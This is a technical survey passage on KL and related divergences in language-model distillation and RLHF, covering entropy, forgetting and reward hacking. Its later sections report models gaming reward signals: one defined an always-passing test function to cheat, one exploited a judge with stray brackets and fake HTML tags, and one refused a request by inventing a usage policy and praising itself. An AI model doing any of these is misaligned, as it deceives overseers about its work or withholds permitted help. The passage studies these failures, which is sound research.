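In SFT, the cross-entropy is the training loss, so a converged model's entropy should equal its loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on the OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters, and on the smaller Pythia models. Entropy and loss matched closely at the end of pretraining, even though developers usually stop before full convergence. After SFT, the OLMo 2 models' entropy and loss matched on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the pretraining data.

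The identity compares the student with its source, not with the initial model. SFT lowered the entropy of OLMo 2 because the fine-tuning data has low entropy. The Olmo 3 Think models lost most of their diversity in SFT, which fits the same pattern.

### When reverse KL lowers entropy and when it raises it

No such identity holds for reverse KL. We can see why when a student cannot tell two contexts apart and so has to give the same probabilities in both. The best compromise under forward KL is the ordinary average of the teacher's two distributions, whereas under reverse KL it is their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one.

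Suppose the teacher gives cat, kitten and dog the probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) in one context and (0.50, 0.01, 0.49) in the other. Its entropy is 0.74 nats in each. The forward KL student gives (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) in both contexts, with an entropy of 1.04 nats, while the reverse KL student gives (0.78, 0.11, 0.11), with an entropy of 0.68. Reverse KL raises the probability of cat because the teacher gives it 0.50 in both contexts, whereas kitten and dog each get only 0.01 in one of them.

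Now suppose the teacher gives cat 0.9 and dog 0.1 in one context and the reverse in the other. Neither word is likely in both contexts, so both students give each word 0.5. Their entropy is 0.69 nats, more than twice the teacher's 0.33, so this time reverse KL raises it too.

Zucchet and Linderman found the same change of sign in a small model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. They kept the model's size fixed and increased the number of contexts from 192 to more than 67,000, each with a randomly generated teacher distribution. Forward KL always left the student with more entropy than the teacher. Reverse KL left it with less until there were too many contexts to fit or the teacher became very uncertain, when the student's entropy rose above the teacher's. In their experiments with language models, the student's average entropy under reverse KL never rose above the teacher's, so lower entropy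 is the usual result in practice.

The generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence has a setting that moves it between the two KLs. Early in training, entropy changed smoothly as this setting varied, but in the fully trained small model it dropped abruptly at a particular value. A developer who tunes the setting in short runs could therefore get an unexpected drop in entropy in a long one.

If the student starts close to the teacher and can match it, the choice of divergence makes little difference. Smooth f-divergences nearly agree when the two distributions differ only slightly, so forward and reverse KL give almost the same gradient on the same text. But this requires the ratio π/q to be close to 1 for every token. A low average KL does not guarantee that, because rare tokens contribute little to the average.

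### The direction of the KL matters more than who writes

Zucchet and Linderman trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on maths problems with teachers of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each teacher, they tested all four combinations of forward or reverse KL with student-written or teacher-written text, for a total of 12 runs of 800 steps each.

Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, regardless of which model wrote the text or which teacher was used. Student-written text gave slightly higher entropy than teacher-written text, but the direction of the KL had two to three times as large an effect. So ordinary on-policy distillation produces low entropy because it uses reverse KL, even though training on the student's own text slightly raises entropy. Each combination was run only once per teacher, but the pattern was the same for all three teachers.

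Students with higher entropy had not necessarily learned less. At a sampling temperature of 1, reverse KL slightly improved accuracy and forward KL reduced it. At 0.6, which favours likely tokens more strongly, all 12 students scored between 43.0% and 46.3% on the MATH500 benchmark, above the untrained model's 42.9%. Some of the apparent harm from forward KL may therefore disappear at a lower sampling temperature.

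Reverse KL can still remove useful uncertainty. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a 1.7-billion-parameter student distilled by reverse KL on competition maths. The teacher's entropy was at least 1.0 at 18.5% of tokens, while the student's was that high at only 6.8%. Such tokens often mark places where a solution could continue in several ways.

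Their remedy keeps reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, average Pass@8 on six maths benchmarks rose by 1.4 points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.4 points for one with 1.7 billion and 5.1 points for one with 4 billion. Average accuracy over single answers rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points. The direction of the KL may not explain the whole gain, because the added term also gives the student more information at the positions where it applies. The method estimates reverse KL from the one token that the student wrote, but computes forward KL over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens.

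Jin and colleagues also argue that reverse KL gives unstable signals when the teacher is uncertain. In a simulation with 80 possible tokens, the student's most likely token changed about 84 times with an uncertain teacher and 7 times with a confident one. The uncertain teacher's most likely token was only 1.2 times as likely as the next, so a little sampling noise could easily change the order. The simulation did not include forward KL, and it does not show that reverse KL caused the instability.

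### When the teacher is a copy of the student

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. The student learns to give similar answers without that information. Since the extra information makes the teacher more certain, self-distillation tends to lower the student's entropy with any divergence, and reverse KL lowers it further.

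If the teacher's weights follow the student's, a narrower student produces a narrower teacher, which can then train a still narrower student. Zucchet and Linderman saw entropy collapse in this way when they trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on chemistry questions with reverse KL, using a slowly moving average of the student's past weights as the teacher. With the evenly weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence, collapse depended on how quickly the teacher changed. Entropy was stable with the same moving-average teacher but collapsed when the teacher was an exact copy of the current student.

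A repeat of the experiment on school maths used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and three random seeds. At a learning rate of 0.00001, reverse KL left the student less accurate than the untrained model. Divergences closer to forward KL still improved accuracy at three times that rate. Comparing divergences at a single learning rate can therefore favour whichever divergence suits that rate.

Forward KL has the opposite problem. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *E2-OPSD* that under forward KL the student's entropy rose above that of a frozen teacher and stayed there. The entropy identity gives a reason to expect this. A student that sees only the problem cannot fully match a teacher that also sees the solution, so some divergence remains, and at convergence the student's entropy must exceed the teacher's by that amount.

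One method compares the student's and teacher's entropies at every token. It uses forward KL when the student is more certain than the teacher and reverse KL when it is less certain. The method improved maths scores by up to 4.3 points over self-distillation with forward KL. But it also shows the teacher a solved problem similar to the current one, instead of the current problem's solution, so the full gain cannot be credited to the change of divergence.

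### Three ablations with three different winners

Several teams in 2026 varied the divergence while keeping the rest of their method fixed, and each recommended a different one.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, wanted models to refuse harmful requests as reliably in Javanese or Bengali as in English. Their teacher receives the request in both English and the other language, with an instruction to reason in English, while the student receives it only in the other language. They measured attack success on harmful requests in ten languages, as the share of answers that a judge model rated unsafe or invalid.

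| Divergence | Qwen-3-8B, MultiJail | Qwen-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-3-8B, MultiJail | Llama-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 12.79 | 9.53 | 2.67 | 3.84 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 10.85 | 8.02 | 2.38 | 2.62 |
| Reverse KL | 10.04 | 7.62 | 2.03 | 1.78 |

Reverse KL had the lowest attack success in all four comparisons. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also used self-distillation to teach refusals, with a teacher told in its prompt that the request was harmful and must be refused. In its experiments, forward KL gave the best average safety and reasoning, ahead of reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon.

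In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student on general, reasoning and coding tasks, and gave the teacher hints about how to solve each problem. Jensen-Shannon divergence gave the best score on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, at 42.5, compared with 41.9 for reverse KL and 41.5 for forward KL.

| Experiment | Teacher | Where the loss applies | Best divergence |
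|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | same model, shown the English request | every token, with larger weights on some | reverse KL |
| *EOPSA* | same model, told to refuse | about 2% of tokens | forward KL |
| Yu and colleagues | larger model, given hints | every token, equally | Jensen-Shannon |

The *EOPSA* method trains only on tokens that bear on the decision to refuse, such as a place where the student would continue with "Then" but the teacher would write "But". Suppose the teacher gives "But" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.01, with the rest on "Then". Forward KL pushes up the student's score for "But" with a gradient of size 0.89, compared with only 0.07 for reverse KL. Reverse KL's gradient is small because it weights each token by the student's own probability, and the student gives "But" very little. If the student already gave "But" a probability of 0.2, the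 gradients would be 0.70 for forward KL and 0.57 for reverse KL. Forward KL is therefore better suited to introducing a refusal that the student rarely starts.

This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Qin and colleagues also put more weight on tokens where the student gives the teacher's choice a low probability. A more likely reason is that the methods train on different shares of the response. With forward KL on every token, the student can become less certain throughout a response, including in languages it writes poorly. This is unlikely to happen when the loss applies to only 2% of tokens. Running both divergences with and without the token filter would test this explanation.

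The safety measure may also penalise forward KL for incoherence, because it counts invalid answers as successful attacks. After training with reverse KL, Qwen-3-8B had an attack success rate of 67.6% in Swahili on MultiJail, but only 6.7% of its answers were unsafe, while 61.0% were invalid. Those invalid answers account for about 6.1 of the 10.04 points in its ten-language average. A student trained with forward KL would score worse if it wrote slightly more nonsense, even if it gave no more unsafe answers.

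Attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct rarely succeeded overall, but reverse KL still had fewer failures than forward KL. On MultiJail, reverse KL failed in about 64 of 3,150 answers and forward KL in about 84. The evidence is stronger on PKU-SafeRLHF, where forward KL had more than twice as many failures as reverse KL.

The *DOPD* ranking holds only when the loss compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Jensen-Shannon and forward KL tied at 41.3 when the loss used the 128 most likely tokens, and forward KL led by 0.1 points when it used only the token that the student wrote. For reverse KL, moving from that single token to the whole vocabulary raised the score from 40.6 to 41.9, a larger gain than any from switching divergence.

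Yu and colleagues gained much more by treating tokens differently. Their full method chooses the teacher, the divergence and the loss strength for each token according to how far the two models disagree. It scored 49.8, while applying Jensen-Shannon equally to all tokens scored between 41.0 and 42.5.

### Forgetting depends on what the model is asked to match

Fine-tuning on a new task can damage skills the model already had. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT and found that reinforcement learning preserved more old skills when both performed similarly on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the tuned and original models, measured on prompts from the new task.

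Many policies can solve the same task, and Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy reinforcement learning tends towards those closest to the original model. SFT instead moves towards the policy that produced its examples, however far that is from the original model. Their reinforcement learning runs had no explicit KL penalty, so the tendency to stay close had to come from how the method learns.

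In the earlier three-response example, a reference model trained on its own correct responses ends with probabilities of 0, 0.967 and 0.033. The reverse KL of this policy from the reference is 1.20 nats, the lowest possible for a policy that is always right. Suppose the model instead trains on examples from an expert who always gives the rare correct response, which has a reference probability of 0.01. The resulting policy is also always right, but its reverse KL is 4.61 nats. Both cases are SFT and minimise a forward KL, so the difference in reverse KL comes entirely from the data.

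Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in a small image-labelling task. They made training labels that solved the task with the least possible change in KL, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forward KL therefore does not cause forgetting by itself.

*Retaining by Doing* (Howard Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that Llama and Qwen models forgot less with reinforcement learning than with SFT. The paper explains this with a simplified model that mixes one distribution for old knowledge with another for the new task. Reverse KL can move the new part towards its target while leaving the old part intact, whereas forward KL takes probability from the old part to cover the target. If the starting distribution has only one peak, forward KL can cause less forgetting than reverse KL.

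In their experiments with language models, however, they traced the benefit to training on the model's own text, not to the KL penalty or the method of estimating advantages. SFT on text the model had recently written also reduced forgetting. This SFT still minimises a forward KL at each token, so reverse KL is not necessary for keeping old skills.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes its objective as reverse KL, but Zucchet and Linderman report that the code uses forward KL. If the published results came from that code, the method's success at learning new tasks without losing old ones is further evidence for using forward KL on student-written text.

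*The Choice of Divergence*, by contrast, claims that a reverse KL penalty speeds up forgetting, and its method, DPH-RL, kept more skills with forward KL. This is consistent with the finding that SFT causes more forgetting, because the two forward KLs use different distributions as q. In ordinary SFT, q is the source of the new examples, which may be far from the original model, whereas in DPH-RL, q is the original model.

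The claim about reverse KL is harder to reconcile with *RL's Razor*, because a penalty that keeps the policy near the original model should reduce forgetting, not increase it. The DPH-RL experiments only partly support the claim, since the penalty made the losses worse on maths but not on SQL.

The multilingual safety experiments offer another test. Qin and colleagues measured general knowledge in 15 languages before and after training.

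| Training | Qwen-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 48.2 |
| SFT on answers written by GPT-4o | 59.2 | 17.7 |
| Reverse KL, teacher-written text | 66.9 | 46.6 |
| Reverse KL, student-written text | 66.8 | 48.2 |

SFT severely damaged the Llama model, while reverse KL did almost no damage. The two methods differ in the divergence, the source of the text and the amount of information at each token, so we can't tell which difference prevented the damage. However, text from the teacher worked nearly as well as text from the student, probably because the teacher was the same model with a longer prompt. This fits the view that forgetting depends on how far the training target is from the original model.

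Training on the student's own text is not always enough, either. In one *EOPSA* experiment, Liu, Sun and colleagues compared a frozen teacher with one that they updated every 100 steps to match the student. Both runs used student-written text and trained on every token. Updating the teacher raised average safety from 83.5% to 91.6% but lowered average reasoning from 60.5% to 55.4%. A teacher that changes with the student no longer holds it near the original model. That would explain the drop in reasoning, but confirming it would require measuring the student's KL from the original model.

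The four-way design that Zucchet and Linderman used to study entropy would also work for studying forgetting. Researchers could train copies of the same model with each combination of KL and kind of text, then compare the copies' old skills at equal performance on the new task. This would separate the effect of the divergence from that of the data.

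## When does a KL penalty fail to prevent reward hacking?

In RLHF, the KL penalty helps a policy keep its old skills, but it is also meant to keep the policy close to text that the reward model can score accurately. A reward model usually learns from comparisons between responses that the reference model or a similar model wrote, so its scores are most accurate for that kind of text. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data. For these responses, superficial features that used to accompany quality can dominate the score. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

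The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it contains no information about where the reward model is wrong. Raising a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 adds about 2.8 nats to the KL divergence whether the response is excellent or exploits a flaw in the reward model.

### Quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they replaced them with those of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

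As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL and fitted the gold score R with two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d).

With a larger b, gains turn into losses sooner. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger proxy models had a smaller b, and more training comparisons also gave better gold scores. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6 nats), and it later predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model.

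Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, they worked no better than early stopping, because the gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, but stopping an unpenalised run at that KL gave the same gold score. At equal KL, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

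*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Picking the highest of many proxy scores similarly favours responses that the proxy overrates. The paper also states a theorem that, as optimisation grows stronger, true reward under best-of-n and related methods has at most one turning point. This holds if true quality rises and then falls with the proxy score, but not in general. For example, suppose the only good responses lie between the 85th and 95th percentiles of the proxy score and between the 99.9th and 99.99th. Best-of-n then picks a good response 41% of the time at n = 10, 9% at n = 100 and 70% at n = 2,500, so a developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the higher one.

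### How much reward a given KL allows

The optimal policy under a reverse KL penalty has an objective value of β log Z, and no other policy can exceed it. So for any policy and any positive β,

E_π[r] ≤ β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β log E_ref[exp(r/β)],

where E_ref is the average over the reference model's responses. Suppose the scores of those responses follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The last term is then μ + σ²/(2β), which gives

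E_π[r] − μ ≤ β·KL + σ²/(2β).

Since this is true for every β, we can choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest, β = σ/√(2·KL). The result is

E_π[r] − μ ≤ σ√(2·KL).

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof of this kind. With σ = 1, a reward gain of 2 requires at least 2 nats of KL divergence, and a gain of 4 requires at least 8. The optimal policy reaches this bound when the scores are exactly normally distributed. This may explain why reward grows as a square root, which the Bayesian view of RLHF had left unexplained.

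The bound also holds for distributions whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. Heavier tails allow larger gains. If the scores follow an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation of 1, the best policy at 8 nats gains about 10.4 instead of 4.

Aouad and colleagues also asked how the useful KL depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the reward model. In their theoretical model, each response has an independent true reward drawn from a bell curve, so comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the dataset. The gain in true reward is then at most

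σ√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the KL exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further cannot raise this limit. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 therefore justifies only about 6.2 more nats.

To test this, they trained proxy models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A straight line in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. In these tests, they selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

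### A heavy tail defeats the penalty

The square-root bound requires very high scores to be very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when the distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Their construction starts from the reference model's distribution and a threshold t. Write F(t) for the reference probability of a score above t. The new policy raises that probability to c/t, for some constant c, and keeps the relative probabilities among the high-scoring responses. It scales down all other responses by a common factor. The extra probability is close to c/t and each response that receives it scores more than t, so for large t the mean score rises by at least about c. The KL is approximately

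(c/t) · log[(c/t)/F(t)].

With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t increases, but the gain in mean score does not.

For example, suppose F(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. At t = 1,000, the policy gives a probability of 0.01 to responses that the reference model produces once in a billion samples. The mean score rises by about 15, at a KL of only 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the mean score rises by the same amount, at a KL of 0.0003 nats. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that gave a probability of 0.01 to scores above 1,000 would have a KL of about 5,000 nats.

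A larger c gives a larger gain, and the KL still vanishes as t grows. No reverse KL penalty, however strong, can therefore keep the objective finite. Equivalently, Z is infinite for every β, so the formula for the optimal policy no longer applies. (A chi-squared penalty on the policies in this example would grow with t instead of vanishing.)

Suppose the measured reward is the sum of true quality, which has a light tail, and an error, which has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model must then have almost the same mean true quality as that model. Because the error is heavy-tailed, such a policy can still have an arbitrarily high measured reward. They call this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

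The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues note that other policies also score highly, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this failure. Responses have a maximum length, so every real reward model has a highest score. In practice, the risk depends on whether the model's scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range a policy can reach.

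### When errors are independent of quality

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's mean quality grows without limit as β falls to zero.

When r is quality plus error, the optimal policy's weight exp(r/β) is the product of exp(quality/β) and exp(error/β). If quality and error are independent and Z is finite, the second factor does not change the distribution of quality. The policy's average quality is therefore the same as it would be with an error-free reward model at the same β. The errors still increase the KL divergence, because the policy also favors responses that the reward model overrates. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the increase in measured reward comes from quality and half from error.

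To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the Pythia-based model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail.

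Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling rated highly. The best one scored 2.2377, compared with an average of 0.3329 for the Llama model's responses, but its log-probability under that model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of

0.01 × (1,339.70 + log 0.01) = 13.35 nats

and a gain in mean reward of 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019. The paper prints a gain of 0.0257, which results from adding the two scores instead of subtracting them. Either figure is tiny. For a bell curve, 13.35 nats would allow a gain of up to 5.2 standard deviations.

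These tests suggest that heavy tails were not a problem for the two models, though a stronger search might have found higher scores. But independent, light-tailed errors cannot explain why Gao's gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, and that the responses a reward model overrates most may be bad ones.

### How errors change the optimal policy

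Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the optimal gain that requires no assumption about tails beyond a finite Z. For the optimal policy π*, the reward can be written as r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Averaging this over π* gives β·KL(π*‖π_ref) + β log Z, and averaging it over the reference model gives −β·KL(π_ref‖π*) + β log Z. The difference is the gain:

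gain = β[KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the original three-response example with β = 0.5, the two KLs are 0.45 and 0.47 nats. Half their sum is 0.46, which equals the increase in average reward from 0.30 to 0.76.

The Jeffreys formula, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues present as disproving the square-root law, agrees with that law for a bell curve. Both KLs then equal σ²/(2β²), and the formula gives σ²/β, which is σ√(2·KL). The formula also applies to other distributions.

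This gain equals the covariance, over the reference model's responses, between r and exp(r/β)/Z. A developer can therefore estimate the best possible gain before training, usually from fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to this limit at every KL, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it even after an extensive search over settings. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Policies with the same KL can therefore differ greatly in how much they have been optimised, so comparing KL across methods is a poor way to judge how close each policy is to reward hacking.

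Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, optimizing a proxy reward instead of the true reward multiplies each response's weight in the optimal policy by exp(error/β), where the error is the proxy reward minus the true reward. An error that is the same for every response cancels when the weights are normalized, but differences between errors have a larger effect as β falls.

The three-response example shows this effect if we change the rewards. The reference probabilities are still 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, but now the second response has a true reward of 1 and the other two have a true reward of 0. The reward model mistakenly gives the third response a score of 2.

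| β | KL from reference | Measured reward | True reward | Probability of the overrated response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 2.68 | 1.63 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 4.59 | 2.00 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

True reward rises and then falls, as in Gao's experiments, even though the scores are bounded and every policy in the table is exactly optimal for its β. A moderate penalty helps because it stops the policy while the good response is still gaining more than the overrated one. Choosing the right β requires some measure of true quality, because the measured reward keeps rising.

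Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the error in the reward estimate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with n models, the expected loss of true reward shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. Their proof assumes that the models' errors are independent and average to zero, so a bias that all the models share would remain.

### When a checker accepts wrong answers

In RLVR, if a checker wrongly accepts some answers, they earn the same reward as correct ones. By the equal-odds result, the optimal policy then keeps the reference model's proportions between them, so changing β doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the third response in the original example is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, it makes up one thirtieth of the accepted answers at every β.

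In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training without a KL penalty reduced that share to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16%, ranging from 2% to 56% across ten runs.

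The problems affect one another because they share the model's parameters. Training on a problem that rejects a wrong answer makes that answer less likely on other problems too, and training on a problem that accepts it makes it more likely. The optimal policy under a KL penalty would have kept the share at about 13% in both cases, preventing the increase but also the reduction. The model and task are tiny, but the comparison suggests that reaching that optimum can preserve a tendency to hack that unpenalised training would have reduced.

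### Does a stronger penalty reduce hacking in practice?

The evidence for larger models is mixed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters using scores from other language models, which acted as judges. When the judges did not reason before scoring, the trained models' scores from those judges rose while their scores from a stronger, gold-standard judge fell. These runs had no KL penalty by default because adding one had not improved performance.

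Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well even with the gold-standard judge, but one of them did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then praising its own refusal. A high score from the gold-standard judge therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks could cheat by defining its own test function that always passed. Without regularisation, it gave an incorrect solution and cheated this way in 49.8% of responses under the system prompt used in training. A heavier KL penalty reduced cheating, but mostly by keeping the model from learning much, as accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. The paper's own regulariser, PPR, suppressed cheating while retaining the accuracy gains.

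### Controlling the gradient instead of the distance

Other methods limit something besides the policy's KL from the reference model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises changes in the reward model's internal representation of the responses, which leaves the policy freer to change its wording. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts training updates to directions found in runs without hacking, which delayed the use of shortcuts on mathematical tasks.

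*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) provides the most direct comparison with a KL penalty. Its method penalizes the squared length of the gradient of average reward. This steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the model's parameters barely affect its reward. The reasoning is that true quality should change gradually between similar responses, so a sharp peak in measured reward probably reflects an error. The proof assumes continuous, normally distributed actions, an assumption that does not hold for language models, so the support for the method is mainly experimental.

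The AlpacaFarm experiments used a learned reward model, and the table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to reference answers. The GSM8K figures are the percentages of school maths problems solved after training with either an automatic check or a language model as judge.

| Task and policy size | Before reinforcement learning | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
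|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, automatic check, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, automatic check, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

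The KL penalty helped in every experiment with a learned reward model or a judge. It helped most when the judge scored the larger policy. Without the penalty, that policy ended training at 1.9% because it had learned to exploit the judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty reduced accuracy or barely changed it when the reward came from the automatic check, which is much harder to exploit.

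Gradient regularisation did best in every row. However, true accuracy in an unregularised run with the judge peaked early and then declined, so early stopping might have closed part of the gap on those tasks.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. In theory, the optimal policy after i rounds is the same as with the original reference and a penalty strength of β/i. Resets gave a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model better gold scores than any fixed β they tried. Because a weaker penalty would have the same optimal policy, the benefit must come from the path training takes. They found that the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses as the gradient shrank late in each round.

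The reward can have a flat maximum at responses that don't deserve a high score. If a judge consistently prefers confident answers, for instance, many similar responses will receive the same undeserved bonus, so there will be no sharp peak for gradient regularisation to steer training away from. Ackermann and colleagues did not observe this in their experiments, but they warn that the method could then cause reward hacking, and that a small gradient would give a false sense of safety.

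## Do chi-squared and other distances protect better against reward hacking?

A reward model's score is true quality plus an error, and reward hacking raises the error instead of the quality. Keeping the policy near the reference model helps if a small distance guarantees a small rise in the average error. Under reverse KL, that guarantee depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors, while under chi-squared it depends only on the standard deviation of the errors.

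### How far each distance lets the average error rise

Write u for π/π_ref, as before, and ē for the average error over the reference model's responses. Since u averages 1 under the reference model, the rise in the average error is

E_π[e] − ē = E_ref[(u − 1)(e − ē)].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the root mean square of one factor times that of the other. The root mean square of u − 1 is √χ², and that of e − ē is σ_e, the standard deviation of the error under the reference model. Therefore

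E_π[e] − ē ≤ σ_e √χ².

The same argument limits how much any other average can rise, including the average reward. In the original three-response example, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.458, and the optimal reverse KL policy at β = 0.5 has a chi-squared of 1.008. The bound is 0.46, exactly the increase in average reward under that policy.

Total variation measures how much probability moves, and each unit moved can raise the average error by at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors. For the Wasserstein distance, if the error changes by at most L per unit of transport cost, a transport plan with total cost W can raise the average error by at most L × W.

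| Distance | Largest rise in average error | What a developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | range of the error × TV | the worst errors on any response |
| Wasserstein | L × W | how sharply the error changes between similar responses |
| Chi-squared | σ_e √χ² | the typical error on the reference model's responses |
| Reverse KL | σ_e √(2·KL), if tails are no heavier than a bell curve's | the typical error and its tails |

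Chi-squared suits the way developers build reward models. Training reduces the average error on the reference model's responses, and people can label a sample of those responses to estimate the remaining error. The range and L also depend on strange responses that nobody has sampled.

A chi-squared penalty also limits how far true quality can fall. If a policy scores at least as high as the reference model on measured reward minus βχ², its measured reward has risen by at least βχ². The change in its true quality is then at least βχ² − σ_e√χ², which is never below −σ_e²/(4β). The corresponding limit for reverse KL depends on the average of exp((e − ē)/β), which a single rare but large error can dominate.

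### A rare response with an inflated score

The earlier example with an overrated response shows the difference. The three responses have reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and reward model scores of 0, 1 and 2. The table uses half of chi-squared so that it penalizes a small change as much as reverse KL does.

| β | True reward, reverse KL | True reward, chi-squared | Overrated response, reverse KL | Overrated response, chi-squared |
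|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
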